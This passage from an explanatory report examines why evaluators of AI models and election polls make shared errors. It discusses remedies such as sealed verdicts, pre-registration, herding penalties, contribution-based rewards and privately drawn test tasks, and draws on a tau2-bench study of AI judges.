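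In the earlier example of shared difficulty, two judges who each err on 10% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones are both wrong on 18.5% of all items. If the second judge instead uses a method that finds the first judge's hard items easy and its easy items hard, both are wrong on only 6%, compared with 12.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is then −0.27, and averaging the two judges is as precise as averaging 2.8 independent ones.

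Nobody can count on finding methods with opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found no simple best way to assign methods for a two-out-of-three vote, except under conditions that are impossible to check in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that engineers have to measure how much a particular system's failures depend on one another, and that this is hard.

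### Different evidence, different mistakes

Evaluators of AI agents can differ in the evidence they use as well as in the model they run on. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four evaluators on 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change an airline's or a shop's records:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final records and the agent's actions with a reference answer.
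- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions.
- The same model judges again with the company's policy document in its prompt.
- A simple rule checks whether the agent changed any records and whether the task called for a change.

The first AI judge differed from the benchmark's scoring systematically rather than by chance. When Im asked it twice about the same run, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs, and it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed.

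Two people then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table shows how often each evaluator matched their final labels, weighted to represent all the runs.

| | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| AI judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
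| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

None of the four evaluators did better than always answering "yes" when judging whether the agent had followed the policy, so different evaluators can all be poor at the same task. The labels may partly explain this result, because the two human labelers agreed only weakly on this question (a kappa of 0.306).

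The other questions had firmer labels. In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. Both AI judges passed all 11, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule failed all 11, so a majority vote of the four would have tied every time. However, in 25 runs the rule mistakenly accepted a change that the task called for but that the agent made incorrectly or at the wrong time. The rule and the benchmark's scoring also rely on the same reference actions from the benchmark, so a mistake in those actions could cause errors in both.

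More information did not reliably improve the judges either. The policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, stricter rather than better at telling good runs from bad ones. It passed six of the 11 forbidden changes without the document and none with it, but with the document it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect.

### Recording verdicts before seeing others

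Herding is the easiest source of agreement to prevent, because evaluators cannot adjust their verdicts towards verdicts they have not seen. An organisation can publish a cryptographic hash of its report in advance to prove later that it did not change its verdict. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and editing the file changes the hash.

There is a good theoretical case for keeping judges from seeing each other's verdicts. In the cascade example, voting independently cut the nine judges' error rate from about 16% to 10%. But judges who vote independently can still make the same errors because they use the same methods or find the same items difficult. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately, and the programs still tended to fail on the same inputs.

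Sealed verdicts also preserve a record of evaluators' independent judgments. Im's two annotators disagreed about at least one label in 62 of the 120 runs and settled these cases in a meeting. Because Im had kept the original labels, the analysis could be repeated using only those on which the annotators had independently agreed, and the main conclusions held. Before settling their disagreements, the annotators had met to clarify what counted as following the policy and then labelled that question again. Their raw agreement on it rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa remained low because both now answered "yes" more often, which increased the agreement expected by chance.

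Saving each AI judge's first verdict takes almost no extra work. For organisations, the main drawback of sealing ratings is delay, which could be serious if one of them finds a dangerous flaw, so a sensible rule would exempt urgent warnings. An evaluator could still get around the rule by talking to others privately or by aiming for the result it expects others to report. It could also seal several verdicts and reveal only the most convenient one, unless someone counts the sealed files.

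### Registering methods and publishing every result

No check for sealed verdicts would have revealed that Survation withheld a poll in 2015, because nobody outside the firm knew the poll existed. To address this, evaluators can register each test by announcing it and its method before they run it, then publish the result whatever it is.

Suppose evaluators withhold every result more than one standard error from the consensus, and the consensus is correct. They would withhold about 32% of their results, and the spread of the rest would be only 54% of what it would be if they published everything. The published results would seem to agree impressively, but a register of planned evaluations would let readers see that almost a third of the results had never appeared.

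Registration also limits what evaluators can change after seeing the results. Im specified eight comparisons in advance to test whether safety checks on the agents changed the outcome. One had a p-value of 0.03, which would normally count as significant, but it rose to 0.24 after correction for the eight comparisons. Im also found that the checks had sometimes rejected valid requests because a length limit had cut off the relevant evidence, but reported the original results rather than fixing the checks and rerunning them. This was one careful study, and it did not test the effect of registration itself. A public register with dates would let readers confirm what an author had planned.

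Registration shows where evaluators use the same methods, but it does not make those methods differ. It may even spread a popular method, since evaluators can copy what their competitors register. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations already covers openness about methods, but a full description can reveal test questions or commercial secrets. Evaluators could also register a plan so vague that it allows almost any analysis, or run a private pilot and register only the tests that went well. A register is most useful if it requires an explanation for every missing result and every change of plan.

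### Penalising results that are too close to the average

Rating pollsters only on accuracy can encourage herding, because a pollster can usually reduce its error by moving its results towards a good average. A rating could counteract this by deducting points from firms whose results are closer to earlier polls than sampling error should allow. Pollsters care about ratings. Nate Silver's January 2026 ratings covered more than 500 pollsters, and Marquette University announced its own poll's position in *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026).

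A penalty of this kind can fall on honest firms. In Wang's example, weighting reduces the standard error of the margin from 3.5 points to 2.3. If the rating were based on an expected error of 3.5, it would penalize a firm for using a better method. Setting the correct expected error requires respondent-level data, which most of the firms that AAPOR approached after the 2024 election did not supply.

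A firm could defeat the penalty by adding random noise. Suppose it moves each result halfway towards a precise polling average, which reduces the typical distance from 3.5 points to 1.75. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3.0 points restores the distance to 3.5. The poll would then look honest, but even a reader who knew exactly what the firm had done could recover only a quarter of the information in the original result.

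The penalty would be even harder to apply to organisations that evaluate AI, because they publish few comparable results and often use tests with no known sampling error. AI judges that never see each other's verdicts would only be penalised for agreeing on easy answers.

### Rewarding added information

Rewarding evaluators for what they add to a panel could discourage every kind of shared error, whether it comes from copying, similar methods or similar training. But the reward can't depend only on being different, because a judge that answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss makes errors unrelated to anyone else's. Adding it to the nine judges would lower their mean error correlation from 0.39 to 0.31 and raise the effective number from 2.2 to 2.6, although its answers carry no information. The formula for the effective number is misleading here because it assumes that all the judges are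 equally accurate.

A better reward would depend on how much the evaluator improves the panel's accuracy against trusted reference answers. That contribution can differ sharply from the evaluator's own accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 67.6% of Kohli's MNLI items, about the same as the average judge, but removing it made the panel 1.3 points more accurate. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from 0.1 to 2.6 points. Fair rewards would therefore require many human-labelled items, and someone could use the same labels to correct the judges' scores directly. If a reference answer were wrong, the scheme would also reward every judge that made the same error.

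A reward based on removal also fails when two good evaluators provide identical information, because removing either one changes nothing and so neither is rewarded. One solution is to reward each evaluator for its average contribution across every possible order in which the evaluators could join. Two identical evaluators would then each get half the reward. But if one of them entered again under a second name, there would be three equal shares and it would get two of them. Polling averages face a milder version of this problem when one firm publishes far more polls than others, and Silver Bulletin limits such a firm's total weight.

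### Private tests drawn at random

Evaluators can also err together because developers have prepared their models for a known test. If five organisations use the same public tasks, a model trained for those tasks will look better than it is to all five. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a remedy in which the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws some at random after the developer has chosen a model. A developer that doesn't know which tasks will be drawn has a reason to train for every task that could be.

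They proved a limit on how much the public loses because the developer trains for the test instead of for what people need:

loss ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest difference that switching models can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the developer's beliefs about which tasks will appear differ from the tasks' real importance, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee is useful only when TV is below one-quarter. Secrecy therefore works best when developers have a good idea of what matters to the public but don't know which parts of it the evaluator can test.

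Drawing fewer tasks reveals less to developers but makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points with one task and about 4 with 25. Developers also learn from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro questions, the public's loss kept growing if the evaluator never filled the gaps in its tasks. If it did fill them, the loss rose at first and then fell. Truong and colleagues found the worst results when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated them slowly, and they say many benchmarks work this way. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, and real developers may behave differently.

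Their model has only one evaluator, so it doesn't show that private tests make several evaluators' errors independent. Organisations that drew from the same private pool and used the same AI judge would still share the pool's gaps and the judge's biases. Separate pools would reduce the shared gaps but make the results harder to compare.

Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Reviewers could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they could read the questions. Secrecy can fail, since a developer that runs its own model for the evaluator can save every question it receives. An evaluator could also redraw the tasks until a favoured company did well. To rule this out, the evaluator could publish a hash of the full task pool in advance and use a public lottery to choose the tasks.
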